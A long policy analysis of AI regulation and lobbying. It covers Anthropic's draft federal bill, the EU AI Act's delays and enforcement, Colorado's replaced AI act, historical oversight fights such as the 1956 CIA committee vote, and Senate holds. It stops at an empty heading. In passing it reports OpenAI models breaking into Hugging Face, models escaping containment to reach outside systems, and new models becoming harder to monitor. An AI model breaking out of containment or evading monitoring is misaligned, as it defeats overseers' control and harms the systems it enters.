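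Suppose the model is about to give a group working instructions for a nerve gas attack that would kill 200 people. The death toll is four times the limit, but chemical weapons are not on the list as Politico reported it. An attack with an engineered virus that killed as many people would qualify. SB 1047 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The words "foreseeable" and "imminent" add a standard of proof. If there is a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone release a virus that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths, but a judge might reasonably doubt that the risk is imminent. The draft could therefore fail to stop some of the very large but uncertain dangers that frontier safety laws are mainly meant to address.

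Mother Jones criticised the same limits, pointing out that AI-powered fraud would fall outside them. The magazine went too far in claiming that the government couldn't regulate a model that might kill only a few people. Under this bill, officials couldn't block such a model, but its developer would still have to test it and report on it, and victims could sue.

### Anthropic's reply to its critics

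Cimino replied that the threshold came directly from California law. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* also notes the resemblance to SB 53. But SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks a company must plan for, however remote they may be today, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when a judge may stop a model. A threshold that is tolerable for a planning duty can be much too high for an emergency power. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

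Zvi argued that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything under such a high threshold. The break-in would not have been enough to block a model, but Cimino said the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. That reporting requirement would improve on SB 53. A court could also halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which Zvi called a big improvement.

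On the court's role, Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He compared it with the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Zvi replied that officials should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He added that even under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has received notice. Involving a judge therefore need not make the process slow if the law allows such orders. Evidence is the harder problem, because Commerce would have to persuade the judge largely with findings from an evaluator whom the company pays and, according to Zvi, also picks. Cimino said Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop companies shopping around for lenient evaluators.

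Anthropic had already experienced restrictions that no judge had to approve first, when the June export controls kept its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. This could still happen under the bill. It bans suspensions by any other agency, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. The FRONTIER Act would also leave emergency orders to one department. The main difference is that it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue them without going to court first.

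The company's position on state law is the hardest to judge. In June it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Cimino said federal law should override state law on AI safety only if it set a very strong standard, and that any override should be narrow. He promised to revise the draft so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether companies can shut their models down. It is disputable whether the draft is strong enough to justify any override. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

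### Dilution, correction or an advantage over rivals

One way to tell whether a change weakened a bill or corrected it is to check what protection remained afterward. Wiener replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, but lying to the state was still illegal. The audit rules became binding when he moved them to another agency. He also clearly improved the bill by telling developers to consider, before shutting down a model, whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. But nothing replaced SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, or the similar ban in New York's act.

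CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched what leading companies already did became law. This could mean that companies can block whatever they dislike, or that legislators dropped unworkable ideas. Experts told CSIS that in 2024 even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome, and negotiators on the EU's AI Act never considered a shutdown requirement. A law that copies common practice can still change what some companies do, because not all of them follow that practice. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological terrorism.

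Before these laws existed, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them said companies exert influence by setting the agenda, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. The bills in California and New York did become weaker, but the interviews recorded opinions about what was likely to happen, so they can't show that lobbying was the cause in either state.

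Illinois is the main exception, because its legislature kept the compulsory outside audits that California and New York had dropped. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, despite opposition from a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

A third reading is that large companies want regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) argues that Anthropic wants to turn frontier AI into a market that companies need permission to enter. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* makes a similar point about plans from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for a single body that can certify models and restrict dangerous ones. Their companies already have the lawyers and security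 teams to meet its requirements.

The coverage rules are evidence against this reading. Each revision in California and New York gave small companies more protection, and Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The companies most at risk are those just above such a threshold. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04 percent for one earning $50 billion.

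OpenAI's record doesn't fit the theory neatly either. It openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called in September 2026 for mandatory national rules limited to the few companies at the frontier. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals, it would have been odd to oppose SB 1047, although the bill would have cost OpenAI money too.

Provos has a stronger point about *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. A court can order an American company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies, and it has little power over developers abroad. Rules that block models could therefore hold back the companies that obey them more than those beyond their reach. This is a reason to test a model before its developer publishes the weights. But Provos's point doesn't show that Anthropic wrote its draft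 to exclude competitors, and the draft's high threshold would make it hard to block any model, including a competitor's.

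## Postponing and rewriting laws already passed

An AI law can still be postponed or rewritten after it passes, because most such laws impose no duties on the day they pass. Before the duties start, someone may have to write technical standards, an agency has to hire people who can apply them, and any affected company can ask a court to block the law. Most reporters have stopped covering the law by then, so officials can agree to a delay with little public notice.

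Suppose standards, staffing and litigation each have an independent 30 percent chance of delaying a law by a year. The law then has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of starting on time. If each step has to wait for the one before, the expected delay is 0.9 years and the worst case is three years. Running all three at once reduces the expected delay to 0.66 years and the worst case to one year.

The European Union and Colorado gave final approval to broad AI laws four days apart in May 2024. By the end of July 2026, the EU had postponed a large part of its law and Colorado had replaced most of its own, both before the affected duties took effect.

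### The EU's dispute over foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and aimed it mainly at particular uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for *foundation models*, general-purpose models that other companies build products on. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing these duties. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the risk lay in how people used a model, not in the model itself.

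The three governments also had the interests of young companies to consider, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives his move as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. The move shows that Mistral had good access to people in power, but not that the company changed France's position, since a government that wanted a national AI champion could have reached the same position on its own.

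Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023 by agreeing that every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it. Developers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to the public. The three governments failed to keep binding duties out of the Act, but their idea of a code survived in a different role, as one way for a company to show that it was complying.

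### Drafting the code of practice

Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. The code was due under the Act by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties began.

The code's list of systemic risks became shorter during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Birhane and colleagues write that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional.

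That describes the March draft better than the final code, in which the drafters weakened this part but didn't remove it. Only four risks require a full assessment every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company must also consider whether its model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Commission still listed threats to fundamental rights among the dangers developers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

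The European code kept outside evaluation, which California's legislators dropped from SB 53. A company that signs must have independent evaluators test a high-risk model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company finds no qualified evaluator through an open search. These exceptions are wide, but a company that uses one must justify it to the Commission's AI Office.

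*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

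### What the Omnibus postponed

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the main duties of the EU's AI Act. A European Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the rules on *high-risk* AI. These rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and AI built into products such as medical devices.

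The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first duties for high-risk AI systems would have started six days later.

| Part of the Act | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |
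| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Frontier developers therefore got no extra time to meet the duties that apply to their models. The delay most hurt people whom AI systems assess for jobs or loans, because they must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

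Birhane and colleagues say that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reports that technology companies spent €151 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2021. Birhane and colleagues also found 249 instances of what they class as mechanisms of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires less of it. They describe the study as an account of what journalists reported and don't claim to measure how much the lobbying changed any law.

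### Whether the missing standards justified the delay

The Commission's main defence was that companies had no technical standards to follow. In May 2023 it had asked Europe's two general standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. Their joint committee missed that date and was still working on the standards in 2026.

The committee had a hard job. The Commission made its request before negotiators had finished the Act, so the committee started work on a text that later changed. It decides by consensus among national delegations, and most of its experts are volunteers with other jobs. Existing standards mostly dealt with product safety or company management, so the committee had to work out how a manufacturer should test for risks to fundamental rights.

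Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members represented companies or consultancies. Those members could have slowed the work, but there is no good evidence that they did. A company planning to sell a high-risk system in 2026 had a strong reason to want the standards early.

The duties could legally have applied without the standards, which are optional. A company that follows a standard is presumed to have complied, and the Act lets the Commission write its own *common specifications* if the standards bodies are late. The duties for general-purpose models did begin in August 2025 without an official European standard, with only a code published three weeks earlier.

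Going ahead would still have caused problems. Makers of some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can certify themselves only if they follow an official standard or specification. Without one, they need an outside assessor, and few assessors were ready. Many member states had also missed their own deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. And a company might have built controls that didn't meet the eventual standard. If compliance cost it €400,000 and it had an even chance of having to redo half the work, the expected waste would be €100,000.

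The EU could have reduced that waste without postponing everything. For example, it could have started the duties on time and exempted companies from fines if they made a documented, reasonable attempt to comply before the standards arrived.

Some of the postponed duties hardly depended on standards. Public bodies and certain companies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and the Act lists what the assessment must contain. This duty now starts in December 2027 too. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), what was missing was a template from the Commission's AI Office, which was still collecting comments on its draft in November 2026. Missing standards are therefore a good reason to delay technical requirements such as accuracy testing, but a weak reason to delay duties like this one.

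The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The final version has only the fixed dates. That is an improvement for anyone worried that standards committees could delay the law, because a late standard no longer postpones it automatically. The EU would have to pass another amendment to postpone it again.

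### Enforcement against general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before the Commission could punish breaches. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained the power to demand an explanation.

It used those powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, sent to developers, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's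 informal talks on compliance.

Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up its questions with its stronger powers, including fining developers and removing a model from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. By early December there was no public report of a fine or an order to change a model.

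Four months is short for an investigation, and a rushed fine that a court later cancelled would not help the Commission. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an earlier letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission may also be considering the risk of American retaliation. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price".

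Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and an Oxford professor who is lead scientific adviser (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). A shortage of staff could delay cases here as it did at New York's police review board, though a new unit may be small simply because hiring takes time.

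### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI used for *consequential decisions* about people, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that made or used AI for such decisions had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and report any they found to the Attorney General within 90 days. Those that used it also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's effects every year. The act did not address catastrophic risk from frontier models.

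Governor Jared Polis signed the act but expressed reservations about its "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it before it took effect. They tried in the regular session of 2025 but couldn't agree on changes. They failed again in a special session that August, so they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

That postponement gave the act's opponents five more months, and on 9 April 2026 xAI used the time to ask a federal court to block the act. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) lists xAI's four claims: that the act forced the company to change what its chatbot says, regulated conduct outside Colorado, left its key terms too vague, and treated people unequally by exempting programmes that promote diversity. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first attempt to strike down a state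 AI law under President Trump's executive order.

Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, then agreed with xAI to put enforcement on hold. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted their joint request and did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) calls this an order "blocking" enforcement, which could wrongly suggest that xAI had won.

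Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House 57 to 6 two days later. Polis signed it on 14 May. The process was a little less rushed than it looks, because a working group that Polis had convened published a similar proposal in March.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the yearly assessments and the reports to the Attorney General. Companies must instead tell people when AI plays a material part in a decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result is entitled to an explanation within 30 days, can correct wrong personal data and can ask for a person to review the decision. The company has to provide that review only where it is commercially reasonable.

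Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as other applicants. Under the 2024 act, the bank would have had to look for that pattern and report it. Under the new law, each rejected applicant can find out why the model turned them down, and some will get the decision reversed. But nobody has to compare the rejections, and a single applicant can't see the pattern from their own. The bank would still be breaking older discrimination laws, but someone would have to prove it.

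The lawsuit was only part of the reason for the change. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration, and the new law omits the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged. But Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the original law. He does fairly well on the three tests for a sincere objection, because he named his complaint, set up a group to deal with it and accepted the result. However, EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that he supported the ten-year federal moratorium, which would have stopped states from passing rules of either kind.

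Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement. His co-sponsor, James Coleman, called the replacement "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. They may be right that the original was too demanding, but nobody can check because it never took effect. Companies had estimates of what it would cost, but it had not yet benefited any Coloradans who could have argued for keeping it.

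### How Colorado's replacement could start late too

The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the court order also covers this law. xAI has 28 days after the Attorney General adopts the state's detailed rules to ask for an injunction, and he can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. He adopted the rules in late November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

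If the adoption date was 20 November, xAI could file as late as 18 December. If the court then took three months, enforcement could begin on 1 April 2027. The law normally gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, so the first case might come in June, three years after Colorado passed its original act.

The order may also rule out penalties for violations committed in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order's wording, which bars enforcement for violations that "occurred or may occur" up to the end of the 14 days. Under a literal reading, the state could never penalize a company for ignoring the law in January.

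In October the US Chamber of Commerce also asked for more time. It wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or the state to offer a grace period or stagger the duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The complaint was fair, because the state was finishing its rules only weeks before companies had to follow them, and its promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding.

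The Chamber's first request ties the law's start to the rules, so anyone who held up the rules for six months, by lawsuit or by flooding the state with comments, would hold up the law for six months too. A fixed date in late 2027 would have given companies the same time to prepare without creating an incentive to delay the rules.

### Deadlines with an automatic consequence

A 1976 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write the basic rules for hazardous waste, but the EPA took more than three and a half years. Companies kept burying untreated waste in the meantime.

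In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress changed what would happen if EPA was late. The law set dates after which companies could not put untreated hazardous waste in or on the land. Waste that met EPA's treatment standards could still go to a landfill, but if EPA had set no standard by the date, the waste could not go there at all. People called this provision the *hammer*.

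The first ban, on solvents and wastes containing dioxins, was due in November 1986, and the last in May 1990. For many of the wastes with deadlines in between, Congress used a *soft hammer*, which let a company keep using a landfill until 1990 if the landfill met stricter design rules and the company certified that no practical treatment existed.

A hammer makes delay expensive for those who would otherwise gain from it. Suppose a factory saves $3 million a year by burying its waste untreated. Under an ordinary deadline, it keeps saving the money for as long as EPA is late. Under a hammer, if the rule is late, the factory can't put its waste anywhere on land. That might cost it $20 million a year, so it wants EPA to finish the rule on time, even if the rule is strict.

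EPA issued each of the main sets of standards on or very close to the date in the law. It left some wastes to the soft hammer for a time but had standards for nearly all of them by May 1990. The hammer seems to be much of the reason EPA kept to these dates, because EPA was far slower where the same law set a deadline with no consequence for being late. Congress gave it 15 months to decide whether to classify several other wastes as hazardous. EPA missed that deadline, an environmental group sued in 1989, and EPA was still making some of those decisions in the late 1990s.

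The bans were expensive because burning a ton of waste could cost several times as much as burying it. Where the country lacked treatment plants, EPA used its power to postpone a ban by up to two years. It also dropped a plan to base the standards on risk, which critics said relied on uncertain science, and instead based them on what the best available treatment could achieve. These standards were quicker to write but could force companies to treat waste that was no longer dangerous. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected part of the last set of rules because it let companies dilute some wastes that they should have treated. Congress then relaxed the requirements for some low-risk wastes in 1996.

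A hammer also penalizes companies for an agency's lateness, even if they did nothing to cause it. And a legislature can repeal it. If the EU had threatened to ban all high-risk AI unless the standards were ready on time, member states would very likely have voted to remove the ban as the deadline approached.

A milder consequence would be easier to keep. The AI Act could have made the Commission's common specifications apply automatically if the standards bodies missed their deadline, instead of only allowing the Commission to write them. Illinois could do the same for its audits by naming a default standard that applies until the profession agrees on a better one. Companies would have something to follow from the first day, and those that disliked the default would have a good reason to help finish its replacement.

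## Legislative gatekeepers and election money

Companies can lobby against a new overseer, but only legislators can vote on it. Some of those legislators already oversee the institution, and a new body would take over part of their work. The US Senate faced this problem in 1956, when a senator proposed a stronger committee to oversee the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

### The CIA's informal overseers

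In the 1950s four small subcommittees of Congress oversaw the CIA, one each from the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and the Senate. They attracted so little notice that in 1961 a member of the House Rules Committee was surprised to learn there were four. John Warner, a CIA official, describes this in *The Watchdog Committee Question*, his 1966 internal history.

Richard Russell, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and chose the members of its CIA subcommittee. He said they met the agency's director two or three times a year and that the director had never refused to answer a question. Another member, Leverett Saltonstall, told the Senate that the senators' own reluctance to ask often limited what they learned, and that there were things he would rather not know.

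Mike Mansfield, a first-term Democrat from Montana, proposed a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to oversee the CIA (Congressional Record, 1956). The agency would have had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could have hired its own staff and subpoenaed documents and witnesses. It would also have received all bills that mainly concerned the agency.

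Mansfield tried to reassure the existing overseers by drawing every member of the proposed joint committee from their subcommittees. But the chairmen would still have lost some control. Russell, for example, had let only one staff member attend his subcommittee's CIA hearings. The joint committee would have elected its own chairman and appointed its own experts.

Mansfield's proposal had 35 co-sponsors by Warner's count and 34 according to Time's *Cloak & Naggers*. In February the Senate Rules Committee endorsed it in a report full of criticism of the CIA, according to Allen Drury's *Congress Check on C.I.A. Backed*. The same month, President Eisenhower's National Security Council decided to oppose the proposal.

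The agency also tried to influence the vote. On 1 March its legislative counsel sent a colleague a list of the Republican co-sponsors, showing how far each supported the president's programme, and advised that a personal chat with Saltonstall would probably be the most effective approach. The memo, Paul's *Mansfield Resolution* (1956), does not show what anyone then said to the senators.

Eisenhower had meanwhile appointed a board of eight private citizens to review the CIA and report to him. Mansfield pointed out that the Hoover Commission, which studied how to reorganise the government, had recommended a citizens' board but had also asked Congress to consider a joint committee. The president had adopted only the first idea. According to *Mansfield Resolution*, research notes in the CIA's files, the agency's director, Allen Dulles, supplied a list of names for the board and pushed for one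 man whom Eisenhower appointed.

On 11 April 1956 the Senate rejected Mansfield's resolution by 59 votes to 27. At least eight of its sponsors did not vote for it, though some may have been absent.

### What the senators argued

Russell's main argument against Mansfield's resolution was that secrets would leak. He said that secrets told to Senate committees in closed session had reached the press within days, and that a leak about the CIA could get its agents killed. He would rather have abolished the agency than let every member of Congress learn the details of its work. But the resolution would not have given every member those details, because it covered only twelve members who already belonged to the CIA subcommittees.

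Albert Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, replied that Congress already had a joint committee on atomic energy, which heard equally sensitive secrets and had an almost perfect record of keeping them. Russell, who also sat on that committee, answered that it supervised factories and guarded secrets at home, while the CIA obtained secrets abroad through people who would die if exposed. His answer gives good reason to think a CIA leak would do more harm, but it doesn't show that a leak was more likely.

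Warner wrote his internal history for intelligence officers, not to win a public debate. He knew of no unauthorised disclosure by any of the four subcommittees. If the same people sat on the new committee, he wrote, the security question was "a standoff". He worried more about its staff, because three or four people working full time on intelligence would see more of the agency's secrets than almost anyone inside it, and one of them might eventually write a book.

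Russell also warned that a small staff would soon spread all over the Capitol. "Most of us are, instinctively, empire builders," he said. He was referring to the proposed committee, but the remark could also apply to a chairman defending an existing one.

Other senators argued that Congress didn't need the committee. Stuart Symington of Missouri listed the members of Russell's subcommittee and asked where anyone could find a better group. Mansfield agreed they were capable, but said they met with the agency only occasionally and had many other duties. He also asked why the president would trust eight private citizens with the agency's secrets but not a committee of Congress.

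Apart from the risk of leaks, Warner objects that access can draw an overseer into making decisions. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal had studied the atomic energy committee and concluded that it used its access to influence decisions while officials were still making them. An overseer that helps make decisions may find it harder to criticise them later, and it can take over responsibilities that belong to the executive.

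In the surviving arguments from 1956, nobody said they were protecting their own authority. There is stronger evidence of that motive in 1966, when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted for a new oversight committee that would have given it three of the nine seats. Russell accused the Foreign Relations Committee of trying to "muscle in", as Kenworthy (1966) reported in The New York Times. That July the Senate voted 61 to 28 to send the proposal to Russell's own committee, and it went no further. Warner thought jurisdiction was probably the most formidable question for Congress. Still, Russell could have cared about both his authority and the agents' safety.

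### What changed by 1976

In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had illegally spied on Americans inside the United States. The next month the Senate set up a committee to investigate, led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The committee found that the CIA had plotted to assassinate foreign leaders and had opened nearly 250,000 letters in the United States between 1953 and 1973.

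The CIA was already opening Americans' mail in 1956, when senators assured their colleagues that Congress was supervising it well. Mansfield's committee might also have missed this, because its members would have come from the same subcommittees. But full-time staff with access to the files would have had a better chance of finding it than five senators who met the director a few times a year.

In May 1976 the Senate voted 72 to 22 to create a permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, twenty years after it had rejected Mansfield's version. Eight of the fifteen seats were reserved for members of four existing committees. Mansfield had offered the existing overseers even more favorable terms in 1956, so the reserved seats can't fully explain why the Senate changed its position. By 1976 there had been a public scandal, Russell had died, and Mansfield was majority leader. The new committee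 still did not guarantee openness, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration hid its arms sales to Iran from it.

### The dispute over a House panel on AI

The House dispute of November 2026 looks similar. Some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer had not said whether he supported the idea. The vote was to choose a leader, so it doesn't show that senators rejected a joint committee.

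As in 1956, the people who would lose the most from a new body already do some of the work it would do, and they have a strong say in whether it is created.

But the CIA's overseers defended an arrangement in which two committees in each chamber watched one agency. Responsibility for AI is much more scattered, and the June draft of a federal AI law might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The case for a single panel is therefore stronger for AI, since no existing committee can look at the whole subject. Secrecy is also a weaker objection, because an AI panel could do much of its work in public. The evidence of motive differs too, since the senators of 1956 gave their reasons on the record, while the claim about the House leaders comes from a news report about private lobbying.

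A select committee might not have much power either. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed one on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for energy, objected strongly. Pelosi got her committee, but it had no authority to write bills. Dingell's allies lost their main protection in November 2008, when House Democrats replaced him as chairman with Henry Waxman. Waxman's committee then wrote the climate bill that the House passed in 2009, although the Senate never voted on it. Replacing the chairman therefore did more for the bill than creating a new committee.

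House members have also formed a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress. A caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, so it doesn't threaten any committee's jurisdiction and is easy to set up. But without subpoena power, it can't force companies to answer its questions.

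### How one senator can stop a bill

A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling it, and any senator can delay one on the floor. The Senate passes many bills by *unanimous consent*, in which a senator asks the Senate to pass a bill immediately and it passes unless someone objects. A senator can also tell the leadership in advance that they plan to object, which is called a *hold*.

If a senator objects, the majority leader can still bring up the bill by asking the Senate to vote on whether to consider it, but this takes longer. If opponents resist, supporters need 60 votes to end debate on that question and then 60 again to end debate on the bill. Each attempt to end debate normally involves a wait of at least a day before the vote and up to 30 hours of debate afterwards. One objection can therefore make a process that would have taken a minute last a week, and a leader with a crowded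 calendar may decide that the bill isn't worth the time.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to an AI bill on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House Accord. The bill would have given federal reviewers access to AI models 45 days before release, 15 days more than the voluntary scheme set up in June. His objection was consistent with his record in 2025, when he led the Senate effort for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

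A senator who supports testing could still reasonably object to a bill like this. Unanimous consent leaves little room for debate or amendment, and the bill raised questions that deserve both, such as who would protect the companies' secrets and whether the government had enough skilled reviewers to use the 45 days. A senator who objects for those reasons can show it by agreeing to a hearing or proposing changes.

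Cruz will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, but he and every other senator will keep the power to object.

House members can get around their leaders with a *discharge petition*. If 218 of the 435 members sign one, they can force a vote on a bill that a committee or the Speaker has held back. In November 2025 they used one to get a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Speaker had resisted the vote, but the House passed the bill 427 to 1, which suggests that almost no member was willing to oppose it in public.

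### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, the government is the main gatekeeper because it controls most of the House of Commons' time. Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After it won, the government included the idea in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation, but it had still not introduced a bill by September 2026.

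Ministers never gave Parliament a bill to vote on, so no opponent had to defeat one. Birhane and colleagues mention the delay among examples of governments weakening AI rules, but they don't investigate its cause. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The second reason may be sincere, and a broader law could be better, but adding the dispute over copyright to a bill about frontier models also gives more people a reason to oppose it.

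Individual members can introduce their own bills. In 2023 and again in 2025, Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill to create an AI authority. But such a bill has little chance of becoming law unless ministers give it time in the Commons, so they can let it lapse without voting against it or explaining what they would prefer.

### What lobbying buys

People without a vote in the legislature can still influence legislators. Eight of the largest technology companies spent $71 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, according to *Capitol Hill Climbing*, a blog series on how technology companies influence AI policy (cainhillier, 2026). Meta had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress in 2024.

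Lobbyists supply legislators with policy briefs, suggest changes to technical definitions and sometimes draft whole bills, but they can't legally buy votes with gifts. They also tell their clients which members might be sympathetic. Many once worked in Congress, including 73 percent of Meta's 89 in-house lobbying staff. A former congressional aide can quickly explain a technical problem to an overworked office, which helps both legislators and companies. But its staff then hear about the problems of companies that can afford to hire former aides, and may hear much less about anyone else's.

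Lobbying can pay for itself even if it has only a small effect. Suppose the eight companies together gain $1 billion a year from staying free of an oversight law, the law has a 40 percent chance of passing each year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. By the earlier formula, spending $71 million a year on lobbying pays for itself if it lowers that chance to about 36 percent. The actual return is better for the companies, because the $71 million also covers lobbying on taxes, immigration, chips and other subjects.

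### Money on both sides of the AI debate

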